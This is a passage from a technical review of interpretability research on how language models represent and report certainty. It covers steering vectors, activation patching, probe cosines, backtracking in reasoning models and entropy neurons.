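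Ji and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors of the same strength. On TriviaQA, random vectors reduced confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the real direction reduced them to 19.0%. The real direction had a clearer advantage on the other two datasets, and averaged over all three, random vectors achieved 43% of its reduction. But random vectors hardly changed how much uncertainty the model expressed in its wrong answers. On Natural Questions, the average uncertainty in the wording of those answers was 0.37 without steering, 0.38 with random vectors and 0.54 with the real direction. The real direction therefore has a specific effect on expressed doubt, but part of the fall in confident errors comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

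A noisy label can misdirect the intervention, and the models lost some correct answers this way. When asked who won the 2013 Grand National, a model repeatedly named the right horse, Auroras Encore, but gave different jockeys and finishing times. These differences raised the semantic entropy to 1.83, so the procedure added doubt and the model declined to name the winner.

The researchers also combined uncertainty in wording with semantic entropy to predict which answers would be hallucinations. This raised AUROC by 0.005 to 0.22 in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Part of the gain comes from the definitions, because a refusal has high uncertainty in wording and never counts as a hallucination. For each model, the gain was largest on PopQA, where refusals were most common.

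### Where Gemma computes its reported confidence

When a prompt asks a model how sure it is of an answer, the model could assess the answer then, or it could have done so while reading or writing the answer and stored the result. Kumaran and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these possibilities. They showed Gemma 3 27B a question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a newline, instructions with ten confidence categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" with a colon. Gemma then chose a category.

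The activation at the newline cannot depend on the instructions, which come later in the prompt. If changing that activation shifts the rating, some of the relevant information was already there before the request. However, the prompt opens by announcing an answer that the model gave earlier, which may encourage the model to assess that answer before the request. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma can assess an answer without being asked to rate it, but not that it assesses every answer it writes.

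For the steering test, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for 25 answers rated "No chance" from the average for 25 rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Hedging words cannot explain the difference either, because the answers were mostly a few tokens long and a check with GPT-4o-mini found no hedge in any of them.

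Adding the direction at the newline raised Gemma's reported confidence, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline, at an earlier colon in the instructions, or at the colon just before the answer. That last position produces the first token of the answer, so Gemma's confidence rating does not appear to rely directly on the activation that produced the answer.

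Three other interventions used whole activations instead of a direction:

- Restoring: the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which pushed the reported confidence down to the lowest category. They then put back the original activation at a single position.
- Averaging: they left the answer intact and replaced the activation at one position with an average over many questions.
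- Swapping: they replaced the activation at one position with the activation from a question that had received a different rating. As a control, they also swapped activations between questions with similar ratings.

| Intervention | Effect at the newline after the answer | Effect at the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21 to 25 | Strongest at layers 30 to 35 |
| Restoring | Partial recovery, highest at layer 25 | Almost full recovery after layer 30 |
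| Averaging | Partial disruption, highest at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 |
| Swapping | Rating moves towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Same shift, at later layers |

The strong effects at the final colon are unsurprising, because the model computes its rating from that activation. The earlier effects at the newline are more informative. Restoring the newline activation at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation recovered none. Swapping in the newline activation from an unrelated question made the rating follow that question's confidence, which shows that the newline carries more than the content of the answer.

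To trace how the information reaches the final colon, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions in 12 consecutive layers at a time, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the question or the answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking its attention to the newline at layers 30 to 36 changed about 21%, and blocking the newline's attention to the answer at layers 22 to 28 changed about 20%. The order of these layers suggests that information moves from the answer to the newline, and later from the newline to the colon.

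Information also reaches the colon by routes other than the newline, because nearly four fifths of the ratings stayed the same when the colon could not read the newline. With the longer prompt, blocking that connection had no effect, probably because information could travel through the more than one hundred tokens in between. In another test with that prompt, preventing every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings. When only the newline could read the answer, 40% changed.

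The pattern was broadly the same with a 0 to 100 scale, with multiple-choice and mathematics questions, and in Qwen2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, restoring and swapping the newline still worked, but averaging it had no effect. Probes could decode the coming rating from much of the written reasoning, especially its last token, so the information was available to the model outside the newline.

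### Token probabilities and activations as predictors

Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether the rating is just a report of how probable the answer's tokens were. They tested this with several regressions:

| Predictor | What it predicts | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | Confidence reported in the same run as the answer | 4.9% |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | Confidence reported in a later run that repeats the answer in the prompt | 8.4% |
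| Six measures of token probability together | Confidence in the later run | 10.0% |
| Newline activation at layer 40, added to the six measures | Confidence in the later run | 38 percentage points more |

The activations contain information about the rating that these probabilities lack. In a separate comparison, which tuned the penalty on large regression weights, the newline activation alone explained about 75% of the variation and the colon before the answer about 20%. The 38 points may therefore understate how much a probe can recover from the newline. That figure also comes from layer 40, although intervening at the newline worked best around layer 25. By layer 40, the model has probably already copied the information needed for the rating to the final colon.

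Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question. The low correlation with token probabilities fits that account, but it would also fit a rating based partly on how obscure the subject seems, because the newline can also receive information about the question's topic or difficulty. Gemma's reported confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Its ratings of the same answer in two runs correlated at 0.63, so the reports also contain considerable noise.

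### Detecting errors

If the newline contains an assessment of the answer, that assessment could help Gemma notice mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. Gemma answered each question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer in a new prompt, wrote Y or N for whether it was correct, and answered again. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% for the first answers to 79.2% for the second.

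The researchers trained probes on the newline activation, which again came before the request for a verdict. They compared the probes with the best predictions they could make from Gemma's visible behaviour, such as token probabilities and reported confidence. They also trained a classifier on surface features of the text, consisting of 100 word features each for questions and answers, plus their lengths. The table gives the AUROC for each method:

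| Prediction | Surface text | Gemma's behaviour | Newline probe, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma accepts its answer | 0.564 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Whether it changes a wrong answer | 0.564 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 0.585 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

In the first result, the probe predicted Gemma's verdict almost perfectly before Gemma was told to give one. This does not show that the probe could recognise wrong answers as well, because Gemma accepted most of them. The text baseline's word features are too limited to identify most trivia subjects. Seo and colleagues' compact text encoder did much better at predicting another model's correctness, so a stronger text baseline might narrow the gap, though it would have to improve enormously to close it.

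The signal reflects more than question difficulty. The researchers estimated difficulty from twenty sampled answers per question and added the estimate to the behavioural baseline. Adding the newline probe to this baseline still raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958 for predicting whether Gemma would change its answer.

There is much weaker evidence that the newline indicates which errors Gemma can correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.614 on 856 cases, compared with 0.585 for the surface classifier, and it is unclear from the paper whether both were tested on the same cases. The researchers got higher scores, 0.81 to 0.86, when they replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones written by another model. But Gemma had often answered those questions correctly at first, so the probe could have scored well by detecting which questions Gemma could already answer.

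The causal tests measured d′, which is 0 when a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and increases as the model separates them better. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the newline at layer 30 raised it to 0.89. A probe could also predict the verdict from the next token and from a token nine positions after the newline, but restoring either had no effect.

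Replacing only the newline's activation with an average left error detection intact at every layer. The last token of the answer contains much of the same information. At layer 27, averaging that token alone left d′ at 0.82, and averaging both positions reduced it to 0.31. So although the newline is enough to restore most of Gemma's ability to detect errors, Gemma does not need it as long as the answer is available.

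### Confidence and backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "Wait" or "Hmm", and check it again. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines this behavior in Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's output. In about 87% of solutions, the models considered only one answer, yet they proposed an answer about eight times on average.

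After each proposal, the researchers inserted a request for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They computed a confidence direction from these self-reports by subtracting the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings. They computed a second direction from whether the model stopped or continued, using the difference in activations between final proposals and earlier ones.

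They then steered the models at the last token of a proposal. Subtracting the confidence direction raised the probability that the next word would signal backtracking by 0.36 to 0.42, and adding it lowered the probability by 0.22 to 0.34. The stopping direction had similar effects on backtracking but barely changed the confidence ratings. The average rating differed by 4.3 to 6.1 points between adding and subtracting the confidence direction, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 points for the stopping direction.

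This asymmetry suggests that the confidence direction does more than predict the next word. As a further check, Cheng and colleagues built a direction from proposals with high and low probabilities of backtracking. It controlled backtracking even better but again had little effect on ratings. Ratings tend to rise towards the end of a solution, so the confidence direction could also have reflected a proposal's position. When the researchers matched high- and low-confidence proposals for position, they removed 83% of the difference, and the new direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

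When the researchers kept steering after a proposal in the middle of a solution, the models wrote an average of 1,323 fewer tokens when steered toward more confidence and 2,511 more when steered toward less. Accuracy changed little. Steering from the first token at a low strength shortened solutions by 8% to 20%, but Olmo's accuracy on the AIME competition problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, probably because the model became too confident in early steps that it should have reconsidered.

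Steering along this direction, which was derived from reported confidence, also changed how certain the models' wording was. When the models rewrote a proposal under positive steering, they often repeated it or stated it more firmly, while negative steering led them to hedge or abandon it. In the reverse experiment, the researchers added a confidently worded sentence to the solution. This made the models finish soon afterwards more often than steering did, but steering suppressed backtracking words more.

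### What steering can establish

Steering shows that adding a vector is enough to change an output. Whether the model normally produces that output by varying its activations along the same vector is a separate matter. Suppose a later component reads the residual stream through a vector u, so that its input is u · h. Steering along d changes that input by:

α(u · d)

Steering changes the input by α(u · d), which is nonzero whenever u and d are not at right angles. If activations normally vary along d by an amount s, that variation changes the input by about s(u · d). With α = 5 and s = 0.1, steering has fifty times the usual effect, so a direction that hardly matters in ordinary use could appear to control the behaviour.

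Steering strength differs greatly between these studies. Kumaran and colleagues' vectors were 6% or 15% as long as a typical activation. In Cheng and colleagues' main tests at a single token, the added vector was as long as the average activation at that layer. Adding a vector of that length at right angles to an average-length activation would turn the activation by about 45 degrees. The later tests on whole solutions used lower strengths.

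In their paper on reported confidence, Kumaran and colleagues checked whether steering pushed Gemma's activations outside their normal range. At the lower strength, the steered activations had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals, which is typical of activations for two different questions at that position. At the higher strength, the similarity was 0.992 to 0.994, below the 5th percentile for natural pairs (0.998), although they describe all their interventions as staying within natural variation. Equally large changes at the token after the newline had no effect on the rating, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the effect of steering.

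Swapping is closer to normal operation because the inserted activation comes from a real prompt. But a swap transfers everything at that position, including any information about difficulty or topic. It therefore shows that the newline carries information that affects the rating, but not that the steering direction accounts for the effect. A stricter test would replace only the component along that direction with its value from another question, then compare the effect with that of a full swap. Because patching a single direction can mislead, the result would still need to be checked against other interventions.

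Measurements without steering can provide supporting evidence. Cheng and colleagues measured how far each proposal's activation lay along the confidence direction and compared this with whether the model stopped there. The rank correlation was 0.49 for Olmo and 0.64 for Qwen, higher than the correlation between confidence ratings and stopping. For the model trained on DeepSeek R1's output, the correlation was zero, even though steering worked well in that model. In all three models, position along the direction correlated negatively with the probability of a backtracking word (between −0.46 and −0.68). Cheng and colleagues caution that successful steering does not guarantee that models naturally use the direction to the same extent.

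The causal evidence on hedged wording comes from steering and the comparison with random vectors. To test whether a model uses Ji and colleagues' direction without steering, researchers could remove the component along it from the model's activations while the model answers easy and obscure questions under an instruction to hedge. If the model relies on that direction, its hedging should then differ less between the two kinds of question. If the difference is unchanged, something else must also be able to control when the model hedges.

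## Whether different labels find the same direction

Probes for different kinds of certainty may detect different properties of a model or the same one. Researchers can check by training probes for two labels on one model and comparing their directions. Miao and Ungar (2026) compared the direction for the chance that an answer is correct with the direction for the confidence the model reports in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They concluded that the two are nearly at right angles, but the angle varied greatly with the method and the prompt.

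### Correctness and reported confidence in one model

Miao and Ungar studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using questions from MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They wrote three prompts:

- solve the problem, with no mention of confidence
- rate from 0 to 100 how sure you are that you can solve it, without solving it
- give the same rating, then solve the problem

They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For correctness, they used the first prompt and sampled 50 answers per question to estimate how often the model was right. They fitted the probe with ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. At layer 21 of Qwen's base version, which has had no instruction tuning, the probe's output correlated with the share of right answers at r = 0.80.

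A second ridge probe predicted the confidence that the model reported under the rating-only prompt. On held-out questions, R squared reached 0.55 for correctness and 0.85 for reported confidence. The researchers compared the two probes' weights, then repeated the comparison with differences in means between high and low confidence and between high and low accuracy:

| Method | Prompt | Cosine similarity |
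|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Solving only for correctness, rating only for confidence | Below 0.04 at every layer |
| Difference in means | Rating only | Up to 0.26, at layer 21 |
| Difference in means | Rating, then solving | Down to −0.63, at layer 15 |

All three results come from Qwen's base version. The paper's headline claim of nearly orthogonal directions rests on the first row.

For steering, Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of the rating-only prompt. Ten of them added a note, such as one telling the model to rate most problems below 20 or to trust its own reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for versions that produced low ratings from the average for versions that produced high ones. They then averaged these differences over all questions.

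Adding the resulting vector raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. As the strength increased from −0.75 to 0.75, where 1 means a vector as long as the average activation, Llama's average rating on MATH rose from 18 to 86. A vector computed only from MATH also shifted ratings on the other three datasets, though much less in Qwen than in Llama. On MMLU, it moved Llama's average from 4 to 76 and Qwen's from 58 to 69. Vectors from the base models also changed the ratings of the instruction-tuned versions.

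The transfer suggests that the direction is not specific to mathematics. But only the note changes within each question, so the direction also captures the difference between instructions to be cautious and to be confident. A direction for following such instructions could transfer just as well. Something besides the steering vector must also have differed between the two tests, because Llama's average rating on MMLU without steering was 48.5 in one and 18.7 in the other.

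Miao and Ungar used the correctness probe to set a target rating for each question, then chose the steering strength that would produce it. On MATH, this reduced Mistral's calibration error from 0.351 to 0.033 and Qwen's from 0.360 to 0.107. They conclude that the models have the information needed for accurate ratings but fail to express it. However, the target comes from a probe trained on graded answers. The same procedure would work with a good estimate of difficulty from outside the model, so its success doesn't show that the model could have used the information itself.

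### How to read a cosine

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of:

1/√n

Qwen2.5 7B's activations have 3,584 entries, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√3,584, or about 0.017. About 95% of random pairs would have a cosine between −0.033 and 0.033. By this standard, a cosine of 0.04 is barely distinguishable from chance, while 0.26, an angle of 75 degrees, is far outside the range.

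This baseline treats all dimensions alike, although activations vary much more along some than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in activations with 8,192 entries. In 100 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cosine of 0.26 would be less remarkable. Probe weights along directions where activations hardly vary can also change the cosine between two probes but barely affect their outputs.

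A small example shows how far the cosine can diverge from what the probes output. Suppose that activations have only two entries and that four questions produce these values:

| Question | Activation | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |

Label A equals the first entry, so a linear regression finds the weights (1, 0). Label B equals the second entry, so its weights are (0, 1). The two weight vectors are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. But the probes' outputs are the labels themselves, and these correlate strongly:

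correlation = (2·1 + 1·2 + 1·2 + 2·1) / √(10 · 10) = 8/10 = 0.8

The outputs correlate because the two entries of the activations do.

The difference in means gives yet another answer. Both labels are positive for questions 1 and 2 and negative for questions 3 and 4. Splitting the questions by either label therefore produces the same direction:

d = (1.5, 1.5) − (−1.5, −1.5) = (3, 3)

The same four questions thus give a cosine of 0 with regression and 1 with differences in means.

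The correlation between two probes' outputs follows from their weights and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the entries of the activations vary together:

correlation = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Ying and colleagues used this formula as a weighted cosine to predict how well a truth probe trained on one type of statement would work on another. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. They also extracted five orthogonal directions that each separated true from false statements well across many types, so directions can be orthogonal and still carry information about the same property.

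The choice of method matters in real models too. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on the same kind of label, which recorded whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. They compared each probe's weights with a vector almost identical to the difference in means for the same examples. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5 7B. They attribute the low similarity to trained weights changing direction to cancel interference, an effect Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues had already described in brain imaging.

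Unstable weights are unlikely to fully explain Miao and Ungar's result. When Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, the two least similar fits had a median cosine above 0.8. But any two fits shared three quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on entirely separate questions might agree less. Cho and colleagues trained correctness probes on two datasets and found a cosine of only 0.08 between them, so two probes can have a cosine near zero even when both are trained to predict correctness.

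Miao and Ungar also ran tests that depend less on a single pair of weights. They extracted ten directions for each label from the same activations. After they removed all ten correctness directions, a new probe for reported confidence kept 96% to 99% of its R squared. After they removed the ten confidence directions, the correctness probe kept 72% to 96%. The largest correlation between any combination of the correctness readings and any combination of the confidence readings was 0.40.

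These tests are better evidence of separation than the cosine, because they measure what the activations can still predict. They show that most of the information that predicts Qwen's ratings differs from the information that predicts its accuracy. But some of this separation follows from the labels. If a model's ratings hardly track its accuracy, two probes that each predict their own label well must give different outputs, however the model organises the information.

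### Why the sign reversed

Miao and Ungar call the drop to −0.63 the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that solving a problem interferes with assessing confidence, and that the model mistakes signs of effort for signs of confidence. But the combined prompt has the model give its rating before its solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the wording of the request or from something the model computes while reading it.

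A change in the ratings could also produce the reversal. Suppose that only difficulty affects the activations, and that hard questions make up 60% of the high-rated group and 40% of the low-rated group. The difference in means for confidence then points from easy to hard, opposite to the direction for accuracy. The cosine is −1 even though ratings and accuracy are only weakly related, because cosine ignores the length of the vectors. A modest tendency to give harder questions higher ratings under the combined prompt could therefore reverse the sign without changing how the model represents difficulty. Comparing ratings with accuracy under each prompt would show whether this happened.

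The researchers also found that steering reported confidence under the combined prompt reduced accuracy, and that larger shifts in the ratings came with larger drops in accuracy. This fits their account, but adding a long vector while a model solves a problem could also reduce accuracy by disturbing the computation.

### Four measures in one conversation

Changing the prompt during a conversation offers another way to see whether measures of certainty move together. *Not One Belief* tested this with 200 TriviaQA questions. After Qwen2.5 7B had answered, the user asked again, agreed, or disputed the answer and proposed a wrong or a correct one. The experiment followed four measures: the confidence the model stated, the average probability of its answer's tokens, a correctness probe trained on first answers and then left unchanged, and P(True). The table shows their average change from the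 first answer to the second, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| User's message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Proposes a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Proposes the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The paper argues that measures which respond differently to the same messages cannot all estimate one underlying confidence. They cannot all be accurate in every context, but they could still estimate the same confidence if other factors also affect each measure. For example, token probability may rise because an answer already in the conversation is easy to repeat, and a probe trained on first answers may not work properly on second ones.

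The probe's scores suggest such a problem. When the user asked again, 81 of the 200 answers stayed wrong, and their scores rose by an average of 0.38, which accounts for the entire average rise of 0.15 across all questions. The probe had learned to score these wrong answers low, so the rise moved their scores towards those of the right answers. The probe may follow the answer the model keeps, as the paper proposes, or repetition may make wrong answers look more like the right answers in the probe's training data.

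The effect also depends on the model and on which questions are used to test the probe. Scores for persistent wrong answers rose in every model when the probe was tested on the same questions it had trained on. When the training and test questions were separate, scores rose clearly in Qwen2.5 7B (0.32) and Llama 3 8B (0.20), but not in four other models. Stated confidence fell only in Qwen2.5 7B. These analyses were exploratory, and the study did not use steering or patching.

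On the first answers, token probability, the probe on held-out questions and P(True) separated right from wrong about equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.85. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. After the user proposed a wrong answer, P(True) stayed at 0.86, token probability fell to 0.63 and the probe fell to 0.65, while stated confidence rose to 0.73. The clearest differences between token probability, the probe and P(True) appeared only after the context changed, but their similar scores on the first answers do not prove that they reflected one quantity.

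### One estimate or several

If every label reflected the same quantity plus random noise, the differences in means should still point the same way, given enough data. For example, randomly swapping 20% of the labels in each of two equally large classes shrinks the difference in means to 60% of its length but doesn't change its direction. Random noise can therefore lower the cosine between two directions only by making the estimates imprecise. If the cosine stayed at 0.26 in a large sample, that would mean the labels differ systematically.

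Noise in the ratings does not explain their weak relation to token probabilities. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments with Gemma, two ratings of the same answer correlated at 0.63, so even a perfect measure of the stable part of the ratings could correlate with a single rating at no more than √0.63, or about 0.79. Six measures of token probability explained a tenth of the variation in the ratings, equivalent to a correlation of 0.32. Dividing by 0.79 to correct for noise raises this only to about 0.40. Token probabilities also depend on spelling and phrasing, so even the corrected figure may understate how much the two have in common.

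*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) directly tested whether reported confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness. Four models answered multiple-choice questions from two datasets and rated their confidence. Later, they were shown each answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran used the probability of the chosen option as a stand-in for the evidence that the answer was correct, and removed the part of the ratings that this probability could predict.

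The part of the ratings that token probability could not predict still predicted whether the model later stood by its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). In the reverse analysis, the part of the token probability that the ratings could not predict still distinguished right from wrong answers (0.69). Kumaran concludes that reported confidence contains a separate signal of whether the model will stand by its answer.

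A single estimate that is sometimes mistaken could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model overestimates its chance of being right whenever a subject looks familiar, and bases both its rating and its later decision on that estimate. Removing the part of the rating that reflects real evidence would leave this error, which would predict the decision but not correctness. Kumaran's argument against a single signal relies on the assumption that the leftover part of the rating is noise that does not affect the decision.

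In the activations, as in Miao and Ungar's experiment, the similarity between two directions depends on the method used to find them. Two probes were applied to Gemma 4 31B just after its answer, before the request to decide whether to give or withhold it. One predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The cosine between their weights was −0.01, although the model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. By contrast, directions computed as differences in means for reported confidence and token probability had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4 and about 0.80 in Gemma 3 27B. The two comparisons use different pairs of labels, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

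Kumaran also split the confidence direction in Gemma 4 into a part parallel to the token-probability direction and a part perpendicular to it. Steering towards low confidence along the perpendicular part made the model withhold more answers, so the effect of reported confidence does not come only from the part it shares with token probability. This result does not require two mechanisms, because a single later component could respond to both parts.

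Other results point to some overlap between the labels. Hedging and semantic entropy correlated moderately in some of Ji and colleagues' tests, and Cheng and colleagues changed how firmly models worded their reasoning by steering along a direction derived from reported confidence. On the current evidence, the overlap between reported confidence and correctness is weak. The cosine between those two directions could be low even if a model has only one representation of certainty. The model would base its reported confidence on that one estimate, which is sometimes mistaken, while a correctness probe would also use any other clue to whether the answer is right.

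## Which components produce certainty and uncertainty

To find which attention heads and MLPs write the certainty and uncertainty directions, researchers ablate or patch parts of a model and check which changes make it more or less certain. The angle between the two directions does not identify these components. The results suggest three different explanations of certainty. A few neurons in the last layer may adjust it, it may be a by-product of answering the question, or it may be the default when nothing in the model signals doubt.

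### Neurons that flatten the output

After the last layer, a transformer converts the residual-stream vector h into one score per token, called a logit. It first normalises h by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, which grows with the vector's length. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W. Apart from some learned constants:

logits = W · (h − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h)

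The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Dividing all the logits by the same number greater than 1 moves the probabilities closer together but keeps their order.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that use this division to control how concentrated the output is. A neuron here is one entry in an MLP's hidden layer. Its activation sets how much of a fixed vector, the neuron's output weights, the MLP adds to the residual stream. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer that had large output weights but hardly changed any token's score relative to the others. They named them entropy neurons, because changing their activation changed the entropy of the output. Stolfo and colleagues worked out the mechanism:

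1. The neuron adds a vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits.
2. The addition makes h longer, so its standard deviation rises.
3. Normalisation divides by this larger number and shrinks the part of h that does affect the logits.
4. All logits shrink by about the same factor. The probabilities move closer together, and the leading token usually stays in the lead.

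Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. An entropy neuron adds a vector that is perpendicular to h and 1.73 times as long. The length doubles, since √(1 + 1.73²) = 2, so the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83, but the ranking of the tokens doesn't change.

To test this account, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation scale change and once freezing it at its original value. In GPT-2 Small, freezing the scale removed a large part of the replacement's effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Rescaling explained about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

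One of the GPT-2 neurons makes correct predictions slightly less confident, but it also makes confident mistakes less severe, as when GPT-2 read "Mes" and expected "otherapy". The neuron is also active in repeated text. When the researchers gave GPT-2 the same 100 tokens twice, it predicted the second copy with high certainty. Capping the neuron at its average activation from the first copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to another 70%, so the neuron had been limiting that certainty. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition lowered the neuron's activation, which shows that it responds to a signal from earlier layers.

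Stolfo and colleagues also described token frequency neurons, which move the model's output towards or away from each token's frequency in the training text. Models tend to rely on these frequencies when they are uncertain. One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppressed common tokens, which lowered certainty because the model otherwise predicted them more often than their frequency justified.

### Later findings on entropy neurons

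If entropy neurons work through normalisation, they should stop working without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2 models one at a time, briefly retraining the models after each removal. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect on the model's predictions. Removing normalisation also lowered the average entropy of the output from 2.86 to 2.53 and worsened calibration, which is expected if the neurons normally restrain certainty. Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large for these neurons alone to explain.

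Entropy neurons do not seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected ten entropy neurons in each model and found largely the same ones before and after post-training, with similar output weights. This comparison does not rule out that post-training changes how strongly earlier layers activate those neurons.

Entropy neurons also slightly influence which answer a model gives. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and checked whether they repeated the false statement. In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 entropy neurons made the model switch to the false answer in 0.4% of the cases where it had relied on its own knowledge, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Where it had given a third answer, it switched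 in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Dividing all logits by the same number cannot change which is largest, so these switches must come mainly from the part of the neurons' output that the unembedding matrix does not ignore. "Confidence neuron" is therefore only an approximate description.

Entropy neurons are good causal evidence that models regulate output certainty. However, they act on the next token, whatever the alternatives are. They flatten a choice between "Paris" and "Rome" in the same way as a choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris", although only the first concerns a fact. They are therefore evidence of a feature for how concentrated the next-token distribution should be, which is narrower than a feature for how certain a claim is.

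### Do answers and confidence come from the same layers?

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated what they call the shared circuits hypothesis, that the parts of a model that retrieve an answer also produce the information about whether it will be right. The alternative is that separate components assess the answer or estimate its reliability in some other way. They tested eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets, most of which require recalling facts.

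To measure certainty, they trained a P(IK) probe for each model and dataset, using 32 sampled answers per question. The probe takes as input the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt. Below, p is the probe's output and m is the model's probability of answering correctly.

The first test was causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researchers erased the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", by replacing its token vectors with zeros. They then restored the original activation at one layer and position at a time. If answering and certainty share components, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both:

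(m restored − m erased) / (m intact − m erased) = (p restored − p erased) / (p intact − p erased)

For example, if restoring an activation recovers half of the probe's lost confidence, it should also recover half of the right answer's lost probability. The researchers used R squared to measure how well this equation predicts m, then shuffled the layers and positions many times to check how often the shuffled data fit equally well.

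In the second test, they set the output of a single attention layer or MLP to zero. Here they predicted that the fall in accuracy would equal the size of the change in the probe's output:

m intact − m ablated = |p ablated − p intact|

Large models often compensate for the loss of one layer, so a third test removed random groups of layers. In each of 2,000 trials, every attention layer and MLP had a 20% chance of being removed. A regression then estimated how much each component contributed to accuracy and to the probe's output, and the researchers correlated the two sets of estimates.

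| Test | Cases | R squared | Better than shuffled data (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 414 pairs of model and question | Above 0.6 in most cases | 403 |
| Removing one layer | 38 pairs of model and dataset | Median 0.33 | 36 |
| Removing random groups | 32 pairs of model and dataset | 0.06 to 0.53 | 31 |

Teplica and colleagues conclude that the components for answering and for certainty largely overlap. On simple arithmetic, removing one layer at a time gave a significant result in 11 of 12 cases, so the pattern may extend beyond factual recall.

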